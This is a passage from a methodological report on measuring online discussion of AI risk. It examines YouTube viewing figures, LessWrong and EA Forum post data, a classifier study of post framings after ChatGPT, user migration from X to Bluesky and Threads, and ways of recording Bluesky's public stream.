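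Trazzi objected that a minute of Miles's videos counted 60 times as much as a minute of Trazzi's own channel, The Inside View, which had a weight of 0.2. He proposed raising it to 2.7. Abramovitch replied that he had asked roughly 50 people about AI safety YouTubers and all of them mentioned Miles first. Three people had also told him they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos. These responses are some evidence about Miles's influence on people already in the field, but little evidence about his influence on other viewers.

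Correcting the underlying data could change the results as much as changing the weights. Trazzi said his TikTok clips should score 389 adjusted minutes per dollar instead of 18, because the post had underestimated how much people watched them and put their cost at $24,000, while he put it at $8,000. Abramovitch defended the higher cost and thought $26,000 would be more accurate, because Trazzi had made many of the clips unpaid. Combining Trazzi's viewing figures with a cost of $26,000 gives about 120 adjusted minutes per dollar, still more than six times the published score.

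Miles thought the post underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. It left out his appearances on another channel, Computerphile, and put his funding at $1 million when he had received about $300,000. Austin replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time.

Others questioned the use of minutes at all. Jeff Kaufman, also commenting on the post, would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long video. The hour-long video scores higher under the formula, with 240 million minutes against 200 million. Dickens argued that a person's hundredth minute matters far less than their first. Abramovitch agreed that each extra minute is worth less, but thought the effect was small because people rarely act on a one-minute video.

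This dispute is about how to spend money. The weights and costs aren't needed to measure how much AI risk content people watch, and it is better to report views and viewer minutes separately. Trazzi's TikTok clips rank first in one column of the table and last in the other, and a single combined score would hide that difference.

### AI in Context's own figures

AI in Context is a channel run by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Its first two long films cover AI 2027, a scenario about how advanced AI could lead to disaster, and "MechaHitler", an incident involving Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. 80,000 Hours (2025) published these figures in late December 2025:

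| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Likes | 363,413 | 156,203 |
| Comments | 35,000 | 14,500 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

Based on the average share of each film that viewers watched, 33% seems a reasonable guess for similar films. It would overstate viewing of the AI 2027 film by about 14% and understate viewing of the MechaHitler film by about 6%. But even a creator's own figures can conflict. Dividing the MechaHitler film's watch hours by its views gives about 9.3 minutes per view, while a commenter put the average at about 13.5 minutes. At 13.5 minutes per view, total watch time would be about 610,000 hours instead of 419,000.

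The team expected the AI 2027 film to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, but it got 8.9 million. One such hit can dominate a monthly series for the whole subject. It can also keep drawing viewers for months. After the MechaHitler film came out, the AI 2027 film still got more views than the newer film on most days. A chart by upload date would put all of the AI 2027 film's views in the month it appeared.

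The figures don't measure how the videos affected viewers. 80,000 Hours says it lacks good data on who watched or whether they changed their behaviour. It estimates that an hour of watching is between 1/300 and 1/3 as valuable as an hour spent reading its website.

### What comments and content studies show

Comments are easier to place in time than views because each one has its own date. A researcher can collect the comments on an old video today and count them by month, although deleted comments will be missing.

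Commenters are a small minority of viewers. The AI 2027 film got about four comments per thousand views, and some of those were replies or repeat comments by the same people. Many comments didn't express worry. Critics called the film speculative or alarmist, or argued that language models are just "prediction tools" that can't become superintelligent. A rise in comments can therefore mean more disagreement with AI risk arguments as well as more concern.

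Studies of AI videos haven't yet produced a time series of comments about AI risk. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (Omeonga wa Kayembe, 2025) analysed data on 157 YouTube videos and found recurring themes of privacy, job losses, misinformation, ethics and optimism. The themes come from titles and descriptions, so they are better evidence of how creators present AI than of what viewers think. A creator may put "extinction" in a title to attract clicks, even if most of the video is about something else.

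Not all videos about AI risk warn about it, so it would also be a mistake to count every view as exposure to a warning. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used a language model to extract speakers' conclusions about AI risk from recorded episodes and sort them by topic and attitude. Of 3,215 topic labels, 43% were pessimistic, 37% optimistic and 20% neutral. One speaker argued that current AI is dangerous more because it is unreliable than because it is too capable. The study labelled this argument optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about system safety.

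### Why a list of channels misses much of the viewing

People also watch AI risk videos on news channels, general science channels and popular podcasts. Miles estimates that viewers spent about 97 million minutes on his Computerphile videos about AI, compared with 46 million on his own channel, so a list with only his channel would miss about two-thirds of that viewing. Abramovitch and Austin left out Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster with an influential audience, because few of his videos are about AI safety and nobody in their informal survey named him.

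A list of channels can also include too much, so researchers need to check each video as well as each channel. The comparison counted all 17 million of the channel's views as views of the Future of Life Institute podcast. Trazzi found that the podcast had only about 1 million, while three videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war had about 12 million.

As with subreddits, a list of today's popular channels can create a false rise. A fairer list would be fixed in advance, include news outlets and large podcasts, and keep channels that stop posting. Even then, views could rise because the same people are watching more.

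## LessWrong, the EA Forum and other specialist forums

Specialist forums are the easiest places to count AI risk posts. Anyone can use a program to download years of posts and comments from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum for free, and tags sort the posts by subject. A researcher can therefore get the posts about AI risk, their text and the total number of posts on the forum. X, Reddit and YouTube don't offer all three. But most people who write on LessWrong and the EA Forum are specialists or enthusiasts, and their interest in AI risk doesn't rise and fall with the public's.

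### What each forum lets researchers collect

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist, founded LessWrong as a site about rational thinking. LessWrong publishes instructions for programs that read the site. In September 2026, these covered posts, comments, tags, user pages and search. Each request returns at most 100 items, so a program that makes only one request for a month with more than 100 posts will miss some of them.

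Researchers who want a full history can use GraphQL, a language for requesting particular fields, such as each post's date, author and score. *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* explains how to query both sites. Some requests are hard or impossible, such as finding every comment in which one user replied to another, but monthly counts need only simpler queries.

The EA Forum, which serves a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, runs a separate site for automated queries. *EA EDA Looking at Forum trends across 2023* used this site to collect a year of posts and comments. A member of the forum's staff replied in the comments, welcoming the use of the forum's public API and apologising for the lack of documentation.

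The Alignment Forum is a more selective site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. All its posts also appear on LessWrong, so adding the two sites' totals counts those posts twice. The Alignment Forum also leaves out most people who write about the subject. One LessWrong user checked a set of recent AI posts on LessWrong and found that about 15% of the authors were Alignment Forum members.

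The start-up investor Y Combinator runs Hacker News, where people in the technology industry share and discuss links. The site's posts are available as a public dataset on BigQuery, Google's online database service. For *LLM research on Hacker News is drying up*, Castillo (2026) had an AI model query the dataset and chart the monthly share of links to research papers on arXiv, a preprint site. The same approach would work for measuring discussion of AI risk.

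Even complete records contain errors. An analysis of EA Forum posts found one dated 1972 and started its series in September 2014 because the data jumped just before then. The discussion of *History of LessWrong Some Data Graphics* mentions a vote spike caused by a data import, and a user who appeared twice among the most prolific authors because he had two accounts. Posts that users deleted before the data was collected are also missing.

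### AI's share of posts

The published series mostly measure posts about AI in general, so they don't show how many posts concern AI risk.

| Forum | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Posts with the AI tag | No more than 30% in 2021, well ahead of the other main tags from about April 2022 |
| EA Forum | Posts with the AI safety tag | The most common tag from March 2023 to the end of that year |
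| Hacker News | New titles containing the word "AI" | 0.8% in January 2022, 10.9% in 2025, 14.4% in 2026 up to August |
| Hacker News | New titles containing "AI", related terms, or model or company names | 16.1% in 2025, 21.9% in 2026 up to August |
| Hacker News | Five top stories each day, February 2026 | At least one about AI on 25 of 28 days |

The LessWrong figures come from *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), by Raemon, a member of the team that runs the site. The number of AI posts rose sharply while the number on other subjects stayed about the same. One commenter counted a lower AI share, about 25% over the previous six months. The two counts may cover different dates or define AI posts differently.

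On the EA Forum, AI safety ranked first by number of posts in 2023 but third by comments and by karma (the total score from votes). Posts about the EA community drew more discussion. Long-term comparisons by tag are difficult because the average post had 1.6 tags in September 2014 and 3.9 in June 2023. The share of posts with a typical tag would have more than doubled even if the subjects people wrote about had stayed the same.

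Researchers can also group the same posts differently. *EA Forum's interest in cause areas over time* found that the share of posts about animal welfare peaked in 2018–19, while the analysis going back to 2014 put the peak around 2020. Such disagreements are easier to resolve on these forums than on X, because other people can download the posts and repeat the analysis. Brooks (2025) sorted the EA Forum's 2025 posts into clusters and offers to share the data and code.

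beekthos (2026), in *How much of Hacker News is AI?*, counted titles on Hacker News. The narrower measure accepts "AI-powered" but not "OpenAI", so it would miss a headline such as "Anthropic researcher quits over extinction fears". The wider one would catch it through the company's name, along with every routine product announcement from Anthropic.

Submissions also differ from the stories that reach the top of the site. *How much of HN is AI?* (lcamtuf, 2026) looked at the top five stories each day in February 2026, and on two days four of the five were about AI. In the same month, 15.9% of new titles contained "AI". Votes probably explain part of the difference, but lcamtuf classified stories by subject, which also captures AI stories without "AI" in the title. A later survey estimated that AI made up roughly 50% to 60% of the daily line-up, up from 40% in February. It combined stories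 about AI with stories written by AI, so it can't be compared with either count.

The top AI stories became more critical during 2025. Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025) reports an analysis in which 27% of them were negative in the first quarter, 36% in the second and 42% in the third. Like other sentiment scores, these percentages don't measure fear of AI.

### How LessWrong's posts changed after ChatGPT

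The most detailed study of AI risk discussion on LessWrong examined what kinds of risk people wrote about before and after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The researchers collected posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" from 30 November 2021 to 30 November 2023 and classified 884 of them.

The researchers first read a small number of posts and comments closely and identified two framings. "Abstract" posts discuss future threats from AI itself, such as a superintelligence that kills everyone while pursuing its own goal. "Tangible" posts discuss harm from current systems, mainly through misuse, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware.

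The researchers then wrote 32 example sentences for each framing. One abstract example was "Nanobots could disassemble all matter on Earth to create paperclips", and one tangible example was about users getting ChatGPT to bypass its safety rules. An embedding model measured how similar each post was to each sentence, and every post got two scores:

framing score = 0.7 × similarity to the closest example + 0.3 × average similarity to all 32 examples

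Each post counted toward the framing with the higher score. Posts with the tangible framing made up 28.5% of the total in the year before ChatGPT's release and 39.5% in the year after.

The study also used a stricter method. It subtracted each post's abstract score from its tangible score, and left out posts whose higher score was below 0.35, which removed 45% of them. It reported the change as Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual posts vary:

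d = (average after − average before) ÷ standard deviation

The average tangibility score rose by 0.044 after ChatGPT's release, and the effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.41, so the standard deviation was about 0.11. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random post from after the release would score higher than a random post from before it about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if nothing had changed. For GPT-4, d was 0.29, which gives about 58%. The study calls 0.41 a medium-to-large effect, but by the usual convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

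Abstract posts, such as those about superintelligence, seem to have become more numerous after ChatGPT even though their share fell. Working back from the study's test statistic gives about 280 posts before ChatGPT and 600 after it, if the second year was the busier one. Abstract posts would then have risen from about 200 to 365, while tangible posts tripled from about 80 to 240.

#### How reliable the classifier is

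The classifier agreed with the researchers on 34 of 40 hand-labelled posts (85%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 71% to 93%.

The classifier probably did slightly worse than a human coder, although the study notes that its 85% score is better than the 80% agreement between pairs of coders. That comparison isn't fair because the classifier's score measures agreement with the group's final decision, not with another individual. With three coders and two options, 80% agreement between pairs means that the average coder sided with the majority about 90% of the time.

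Classifier errors wouldn't necessarily create a false rise. If the classifier got 15% of each kind of post wrong in both years, the true shares under the earlier correction formula would be about 19% and 35%, a rise of 16 percentage points instead of the measured 11.

The more serious problem is that the classifier's error rate may have changed between the two years. At least one tangible example names ChatGPT, which nobody could have mentioned before its release. The classifier would be more likely to label a post about superintelligence as tangible if it mentioned ChatGPT in passing than if it made the same argument a year earlier without the name. Suppose 20% of posts were really tangible in both years and the classifier found 85% of those. Wrongly labelling 14% of abstract posts as tangible in the first year and 28% in the second would then produce the whole reported rise. Forty posts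 are too few to rule this out. A researcher could test for this by replacing every product name with "the model" and running the classifier again.

The 0.35 cutoff doesn't fully solve the problem of unclear posts, because it applies to the higher of a post's two scores rather than to the gap between them. A post that scores 0.50 for abstract and 0.49 for tangible is kept, while one that scores 0.34 and 0.10 is excluded, even though its framing is much clearer.

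The study also concludes that the forum hasn't split into two camps, partly because 94% of authors wrote posts of both kinds when it included the less clear-cut ones. This can't be a percentage of all the authors, who numbered about 450. More than 420 of them would each have needed at least one tangible post, and there were fewer than 350 in total.

#### What caused the shift

GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, so about 70% of the year "after ChatGPT" was also after GPT-4. The two results are therefore based mostly on the same posts, and a gradual change over the two years could produce both. Dividing the data into three periods, before ChatGPT, between the releases and after GPT-4, would separate the two results better.

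The first year may also have been unusually abstract. In spring 2022 Yudkowsky published two widely read posts arguing that AI would probably kill everyone, and many people wrote responses. Some of the later shift could be the forum returning to a more typical mix.

Tags add another uncertainty because readers can tag other people's posts. One LessWrong user described regularly adding the AI tag to posts that lacked it. If readers tagged posts about misuse more consistently after ChatGPT, the tangible share would rise without any change in what people wrote. It would be safer to download and classify every post from both years, whatever its tags.

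The study provides reasonable evidence that tagged posts on LessWrong came to focus more on current systems. It doesn't establish how large the change was or how much of it was due to ChatGPT.

### Votes and newcomers

On LessWrong, votes from people with more karma count for more, so a post's score doesn't show how many people supported it. If a newcomer's vote is worth one point and an experienced user's is worth five, ten newcomers raise a post's score as much as two experienced users. Average scores can also rise over the years just because regular users have gained karma. The forum's data include the number of votes on each post, which is a better measure of how many people reacted.

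People also vote based on how much of a subject they want to see. In the comments on Raemon's post, one reader admitted to downvoting AI posts more readily because there were too many, and another argued that this is what votes are for. A low score on an AI risk post may just mean that readers are tired of the topic.

Setting a minimum score can also affect the number of posts counted. Raemon's chart includes only posts with a score of zero or more, and AI's share is even higher with a stricter cutoff. It is better to count every published post and show results for high-scoring posts separately.

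In early 2023, as public debate about AI was growing, both forums also changed which posts they promote. LessWrong began giving posts about rationality extra prominence in its list of latest posts, and the EA Forum moved discussions about its own community off the front page. These changes could easily have affected votes and comments on AI posts, so post counts are probably more reliable than either for that period.

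Moderators affect post counts more directly. LessWrong's moderators review every new user's first contribution and list the posts they reject on a public page. *Raemon's Shortform* describes newcomers submitting what looks like AI-written text, often from a chatbot that has been playing the part of an AI becoming conscious. One commenter spent 20 minutes asking chatbots where to post such material, and the chatbots suggested LessWrong every time.

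Because moderators screen newcomers' posts, a surge of outside interest may barely show up in what is published. If 50 newcomers submit posts about AI risk one month and 500 the next, but moderators accept 20 each time, the count of published posts stays the same. Researchers can check for this by also counting rejected posts, though many of those may reflect chatbot use more than public concern.

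Rules on AI-written text also affect what gets published. LessWrong lets AI agents post without a human collaborator only in exceptional cases, such as when an agent has little-known information that it believes could greatly improve humanity's future. The EA Forum (2026) began labelling posts automatically on 3 July 2026, using Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. It had previously asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some did so unnecessarily and others understated how much they used it. The new policy doesn't apply to older posts, so researchers can't use a count of labelled posts to tell whether AI writing increased that summer.

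### Specialists and the public

AI posts on LessWrong increased sharply about seven months before ChatGPT's release. Raemon attributes this to Yudkowsky's posts, the appearance at around the same time of two impressive AI systems, Google's PaLM and OpenAI's DALL-E 2, and new training programmes that were bringing more people into AI safety research. Someone using LessWrong to track public attention would date the surge to spring 2022, when few people outside the field were discussing AI risk.

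Post counts from the EA Forum can mislead in the opposite direction. Monthly posts peaked in August 2022, when a prominent book associated with the movement came out. Comments peaked that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major EA donor, collapsed. Both declined during 2023, even as the pause letter and the extinction statement brought AI risk into the news. The number of AI posts there depends partly on how the movement is doing, so the share of all posts that are about AI is more informative.

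LessWrong's users also differ from the general population. In its 2023 community survey, the median age was 29, and 57% of respondents worked in computing. Only 558 people chose to answer, so the figures are approximate. The growth in AI posts may have made the forum even more specialised. Several commenters on Raemon's post said they had hidden AI posts or were visiting less often because of them, and one said the discussion caused severe anxiety. People who leave for this reason may be very worried about AI, but counts of forum discussion no longer include them.

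Views common on these forums can be unpopular elsewhere. Brooks and Dupuis used a language model to compare posts about AI on Bluesky with posts on Truth Social, a network popular with US conservatives. Bluesky users mostly ridiculed AI safety concerns, while some Truth Social users took warnings about superintelligence seriously. Dupuis described the work as exploratory and said the Truth Social data weren't very good. Still, neither group resembles LessWrong users, who have debated for more than a decade how to prevent an AI catastrophe.

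Specialist forums can still help researchers who study larger platforms choose search terms. New terms for AI risk often appear among specialists first, so a researcher can look for them in recent LessWrong posts and add them to searches of X or Reddit. Researchers will need another source for terms that the public invents.

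## How movement to Bluesky and other platforms changes the series

When people who discuss AI risk move to another site, counts fall on the site they left, even if they are as worried as before. Many X users have joined other networks since Elon Musk took over the company, then called Twitter, on 27 October 2022. Most of the ones researchers tracked also kept using X, and people who work on AI still gather there. The takeover came five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a comparison of tweets from before and after the release also largely compares Twitter under two owners.

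### Who left X and where they went

Most journalists initially stayed on Twitter after Musk's takeover. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Remain on Twitter, but Tweet Slightly Less* (2023) describes a study that tracked about 4,000 journalists at 19 US outlets until the end of January 2023. Few had deactivated their accounts. On average they tweeted 3% less than before the takeover, though those at right-leaning outlets tended to tweet more.

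People who tweeted about the environment left in much larger numbers. According to SEJ's *Alarm At Exodus Of Climate Voices On Twitter After Musk Takeover*, about half of those who regularly tweeted about the climate and nature crises abandoned the site. Their departure alone could have caused a steep fall in the number of climate tweets. Because departures differ this much between subjects, the losses in one are a poor guide to the losses in another.

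Early in the migration, many users tried Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, but few gave up Twitter. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) found that, in a sample of about 2,000 users who had registered on Mastodon, 98.5% tweeted in the 30 days before registering and 99.1% in the 30 days after. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (2024) found that, among academics who joined Mastodon early, about 10% had locked their Twitter accounts, 7% were semi-active and 3% had been inactive since November 2022, which leaves about 80% still active. Locking an account hides old tweets as well as new ones, so a search run today finds fewer tweets from 2021 than one run at the time.

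*Reputation Transfer in the Twitter Diaspora* (Radivojevic, Adams and colleagues, 2024) looked for 117,919 X usernames on three other networks and found 7,740 on Threads, 1,019 on Mastodon and 380 on Truth Social. People with accounts elsewhere were more likely to have kept their X accounts than people without. The method misses anyone who chose a new username and can mistake two people with the same username for one person. The Truth Social figure is probably too low, because it comes from an existing dataset of 454,000 users.

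Bluesky grew most after the US election of November 2024. Columbia Journalism Review reported that more than 115,000 US users deactivated their X accounts the day after the vote, and that the Guardian and the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia stopped posting on X that month.

The largest study of individual users, *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (Quelle, Denker and colleagues, 2025), matched 276,431 academics on X against 16.7 million Bluesky accounts. By December 2024, 18% of the academics had opened a Bluesky account. The rate was 31.3% in the arts and humanities and 15.7% in engineering and computer science. By early 2025, 81% of those who joined Bluesky still had their X accounts, and 82% of these were active, compared with 69% of academics who hadn't joined. Heavy X users were the most likely to join, so academics often opened a Bluesky account as a hedge.

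Academics who had mentioned AI on Twitter were 4.7 percentage points more likely to join Bluesky than similar academics in the same field who hadn't. Of the subjects tested, only Twitter itself was more strongly linked to joining, and affirmative action was linked equally strongly. The tweets come from an archive collected in January 2023, before the pause letter, and the search terms covered AI in general, so the result doesn't show that people worried about AI risk were more likely to move.

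Counting accounts exaggerates how much discussion moved. Pew Research Center's *Bluesky has caught on with many news influencers, but X remains popular* followed 500 people with large audiences who regularly post about current events. The share with a Bluesky account rose from 21% before the 2024 election to 43% by March 2025, while 82% still had an X account. Over the first three months of 2025, 321 of them published 348,909 posts on X (about 1,090 each) and 134 published 20,489 on Bluesky (about 150 each). Bluesky therefore had 5.5% of the posts across the two sites. The sample was drawn from five other sites, including X, so it leaves out people who built their audience on Bluesky.

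### How big the networks are now

Far fewer people use Bluesky than have registered. *Who Belongs Together* (2026) reports that it grew from three million users when it opened to the public in February 2024 to 25.9 million that December. *Bluesky this week* (2026), from the third-party counter bskycheck, lists 2.74 million active accounts for 9–15 November 2026. Of these, 1.29 million posted, writing 25 million posts in total, or about 3.6 million a day.

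Bluesky had more posts per day while it was growing than in November 2026. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) recorded more than a billion posts over about 165 days, judging by its figures for new accounts, or roughly six million a day. If AI risk had the same share of posts in both periods, the daily count of posts about it would be about 40% lower in November 2026.

Threads, Meta's rival to X, is much larger than Bluesky. It reached half a billion monthly users in June 2026 (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Threads app now has half a billion monthly users*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has since told investors that it has overtaken X in monthly users, but Meta published no number to support this (Ehsan, 2026, *Meta's Threads Now Has More Monthly Users Than X*). In January, Threads had 141.5 million daily mobile users, about 13% more than X. Threads is the biggest alternative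 to X, but no one seems to have published a count of AI risk posts on it, which leaves the largest gap in the data.

Journalists use X less than they used to. In PR Newswire's *Quick Takeaways from the 2026 State of the Media Report* (2026), 37% of surveyed journalists said they used X regularly for work, and 62% said they used LinkedIn.

People who work on AI seem to have moved toward X instead. It was still their main meeting place in September 2026, according to Axios. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opened an account in July, Zuckerberg started posting there again this year, and researchers at Chinese labs use it to reach foreign audiences. These examples of prominent people don't measure where AI researchers post overall, but they suggest that a series limited to insiders on X has lost less to other networks than one meant to cover the public.

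### How the overall share can fall when neither site's does

Suppose people write 100,000 posts a month across X and Bluesky. X has 90% of them, and 2% of its posts are about AI risk. Bluesky has the other 10%, and 0.5% of its posts are about AI risk. Later the total is the same, but X's share has fallen to 60% and Bluesky's has risen to 40%.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk posts on X | 1,800 | 1,200 | −33% |
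| AI risk posts on Bluesky | 50 | 200 | +300% |
| Share of X posts about AI risk | 2% | 2% | None |
| Share of Bluesky posts about AI risk | 0.5% | 0.5% | None |
| Overall share | 1.85% | 1.4% | −24% |

Counting only X posts would show discussion falling by a third, and counting only Bluesky posts would show it quadrupling, even though each site's users talk about AI risk as much as before.

To separate the two kinds of change, let *w* be a platform's fraction of all posts and *r* the fraction of its own posts that are about AI risk. The overall share is *w* × *r* added up over all platforms, and it changes by:

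change in overall share = sum of (average *w* × change in *r*) + sum of (average *r* × change in *w*)

Each average is the mean of the values before and after. The first sum is the change within platforms and the second is the change between them. In the example, the first sum is zero and the second is 2% × (−0.3) + 0.5% × 0.3 = −0.45 percentage points, the whole fall from 1.85% to 1.4%.

The changes within and between platforms can also have opposite signs. If the share on X had risen from 2% to 2.5% during the same move, the overall share would have fallen from 1.85% to 1.7%. The change within platforms is 0.75 × 0.5, or about +0.38 points, and the change between them is about −0.53 points. A chart of the overall share would show a small decline even though X's users were talking about AI risk a quarter more.

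The formula treats each platform's users as one group, so it can't separate a change in people's habits from a change in who uses the platform. Suppose the 30,000 posts that moved from X came from people who seldom discuss AI risk, with a share of 0.5%, and nobody's posting habits changed. The move takes 150 AI risk posts off X, leaving 1,650 among the remaining 60,000. X's share rises from 2% to 2.75%, and the formula gives a within-platform rise of 0.56 points, offset by an equal between-platform fall.

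To rule this out, a researcher has to follow the same people on both sites. The 740 X accounts described earlier could be a starting point, but searching for them by username alone may not be enough. Only 53% of the academics whom Quelle and colleagues matched used the same handle on X and Bluesky, so such a search would have missed almost half of them.

Cross-posting also inflates counts that combine platforms. Zuckerberg often posts the same thing on X and Threads, according to *Threads might be bigger than X, says Zuckerberg* (Hutchinson, 2026). If 1,000 people each write one AI risk post on X and 300 of them start copying it to Threads, the combined count rises to 1,300 with no new writers or arguments. Researchers can remove identical posts by the same person if they have matched that person's accounts.

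The formula also requires *w*, which has to be estimated because X doesn't publish its total number of posts. Counts of the everyday words suggested earlier as a denominator can give a rough estimate. If 9,000 English posts on X and 1,000 on Bluesky contain "breakfast" on the same day, X has about 90% of the English posts on the two sites, assuming the word is equally common in English posts on both. If this estimate is too uncertain, publishing each platform's share separately is better than combining them.

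Buying a combined count doesn't avoid the problem, because the supplier may add platforms. *Are there stars in Bluesky after the return of Donald Trump* (2025) notes that Altmetric, a company that tracks online mentions of research papers, announced on 3 December 2024 that it would include Bluesky. Totals that include Bluesky aren't comparable with earlier ones. The later section on joining series deals with such breaks.

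Users in one country can also move suddenly. A court suspended X in Brazil on 30 August 2024. Within 30 days, about 7% of the Brazilian academics in the study by Quelle and colleagues had joined Bluesky, compared with 0.37% across the whole network. A worldwide count of AI risk posts on X would have lost most of its Brazilian posts during the ban, while an English-only count would have changed little.

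### Recording Bluesky's public stream

Bluesky makes it easy to count both the posts about AI risk and all posts. Each user's posts sit on a Personal Data Server, and services called relays merge the updates from many servers into one public feed, as *MurkySky* (2025) explains. This feed, called the firehose, carries new posts, likes, reposts and follows as they happen. *The Dawn of Decentralized Social Media* found that anyone could read it for free without logging in.

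A researcher has to keep a program running to record new Bluesky posts as they appear. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a working system that finds posts about academic papers. A rented Amazon server reads each new post, keeps those that match a filter and marks any that users later delete. The same design would work for posts about AI risk, with a classifier replacing the paper filter. Marking deletions lets the researcher report both how many posts people wrote and how many remain.

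The cost depends mostly on how much the researcher stores. At 3.6 million posts a day and an assumed kilobyte per post, a full text archive grows by about 3.6 gigabytes a day, or 1.3 terabytes a year. If 0.5% of posts match, storing only those posts and a daily total takes less than 7 gigabytes a year. A small server for this reduced archive probably costs no more than tens of dollars a month, though someone also has to check that it is still running.

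That checking matters because, in 2024, a program that lost its connection to the stream could recover only the previous 72 hours of events. If it stopped on a Friday evening and nobody noticed until Tuesday morning, the posts from that Friday night would be missing.

Published recordings of Bluesky differ widely in how many posts they contain per day. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) collected 383 million posts from March to June 2025. If that covers all four months, the average is 3.1 million a day, about half the rate in *Politics and polarization on Bluesky*. Posting may have dropped after the post-election wave, and one of the recordings may also be missing posts. Comparing each day's total with an outside counter would reveal large gaps. If the missing posts are typical, dividing the number of AI risk posts by the total from the same recording removes most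 of the error.

Researchers who didn't record the stream can still recover much of the past activity from users' data servers. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) collected posts, likes and blocks this way for a complete list of users. Other researchers have published archives. For example, the archive described in *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight* (2024) contains about 235 million posts from more than four million accounts.

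A history collected this way contains only what users have kept. In the week of 9–15 November 2026, bskycheck counted 16,145 deleted accounts and 14,418 deactivated ones. At that rate, more than 800,000 accounts would be deleted in a year, along with their old posts. As on Reddit, the data would understate activity in older months.

The stream also doesn't include impression counts, so it can't show how many people saw a post. Likes and reposts are a rough substitute, and they fluctuate for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Across Bluesky, likes fell 15% in that November week while posts fell 6%, so likes per post fell about 10%. A drop of that size in likes per AI risk post would have matched the site-wide change.

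### What people on Bluesky and Truth Social say about AI

Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, come closest to providing a time series of AI discussion on the platform. They found groups of users through starter packs, which are shared lists of accounts to follow, and collected their posts from January 2025 to the start of August 2026. They then counted weekly posts that mentioned five families of AI models.

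Most events produced a short burst of posts, followed by a return to the usual level. The largest burst came with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released on 20 January 2025. Groups close to AI posted slightly more soon after the release, but the main reaction came after 27 January, when the DeepSeek app topped Apple's US chart and Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value. Posts about Claude instead rose in early 2026 and stayed high, with further spikes.

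In January and February 2025, DeepSeek was mentioned by 19.8% of members in groups promoting AI, 16% in groups opposing it, 10.7% of AI researchers and 0.4% of marine biologists. A wave of new users can therefore change AI's share of posts on Bluesky, depending on who joins. The within-and-between formula also works for groups inside a platform. The study covers talk about AI models, not AI risk, and ends before Jacob Coxon's resignation.

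The main source on attitudes to AI risk is the second part of the project by Brooks and Dupuis, published in November 2025. Dupuis studied how the US left and right discuss AI, using Bluesky and Truth Social to represent them. Each site had roughly two million daily users.

They started with about 500,000 Bluesky posts and 70,000 Truth Social posts that contained AI-related keywords, then removed those that weren't about AI as a technology. The language model GPT-5 extracted about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts per site and rated each claim's attitude to AI. Dupuis grouped the claims by meaning and kept 30 groups, containing 3,460 posts, in which both sites were well represented. GPT-5 then listed 107 points of agreement and 102 of disagreement, some of them repeats. It sometimes took a joke literally and cited a post that meant the opposite.

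Many Bluesky users dismissed AI as hype and "slop", and considered using it a moral failing. The ridicule of AI safety mentioned earlier fits this wider dislike. Dupuis saw Truth Social users cite Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI 2027 scenario in good faith, but saw only hostility toward both on Bluesky. Users of both sites distrusted technology billionaires and feared AI surveillance and deepfakes.

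Dupuis wrote that 64% of Bluesky claims were "very negative" about AI, compared with 15% on Truth Social, but these figures are in doubt. A reader, Jonny Spicer, pointed out that the chart showed 64% of Bluesky claims as somewhat negative and 15% as very negative, with a larger share of very negative claims on Truth Social. If the chart is right, 79% of Bluesky claims were negative to some degree.

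Dupuis agreed that this was worth pointing out but didn't say which version was correct. He called the work "fairly low-effort" and said it wasn't rigorous enough for firm conclusions. He was more confident that Bluesky had almost no posts in favour of AI, because he had also searched by hand and struggled to find any. He had already warned that heavier filtering of the Bluesky posts might explain why opinions on Truth Social looked more varied.

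The project doesn't report what share of either site's posts concern AI risk, so it doesn't provide a value of *r* for the formula. Its finding about ridicule still matters because counts of AI risk posts include those that mock the idea. Suppose 70% of AI risk posts on X and 20% of those on Bluesky treat the danger as serious. If Bluesky's share of all AI risk posts grows from 5% to 25%, the overall share that treats the danger as serious falls from 67.5% to 57.5%, even though opinion on each site hasn't changed.

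## Bots, brigading and paid promotion

Counts of AI risk posts include some from fake accounts and some that sponsors paid for. In 2026, investigators found both in the AI debate, mostly on related subjects such as chip exports. No one seems to have measured what fraction of AI risk discussion is fake or sponsored, and the fractions found for other subjects vary too much to use as estimates.

### Which figures move

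Five kinds of activity can distort a series, and they affect different metrics.

| Activity | Posts | Distinct accounts | Views and reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts | Up | Up, usually by less than posts | Up if the accounts also like and repost, otherwise little change |
| AI-written posts by real users | Up if writing takes less effort | Little change | Little change |
| Brigading | Up in the target community, or down if reports lead to removals | Up in the target community | Votes swing up or down |
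| Purchased reach | Little direct change | Little direct change | Views up |
| Paid creators | Up slightly, or a lot if there are many small creators | The same | Views up, sometimes enormously |

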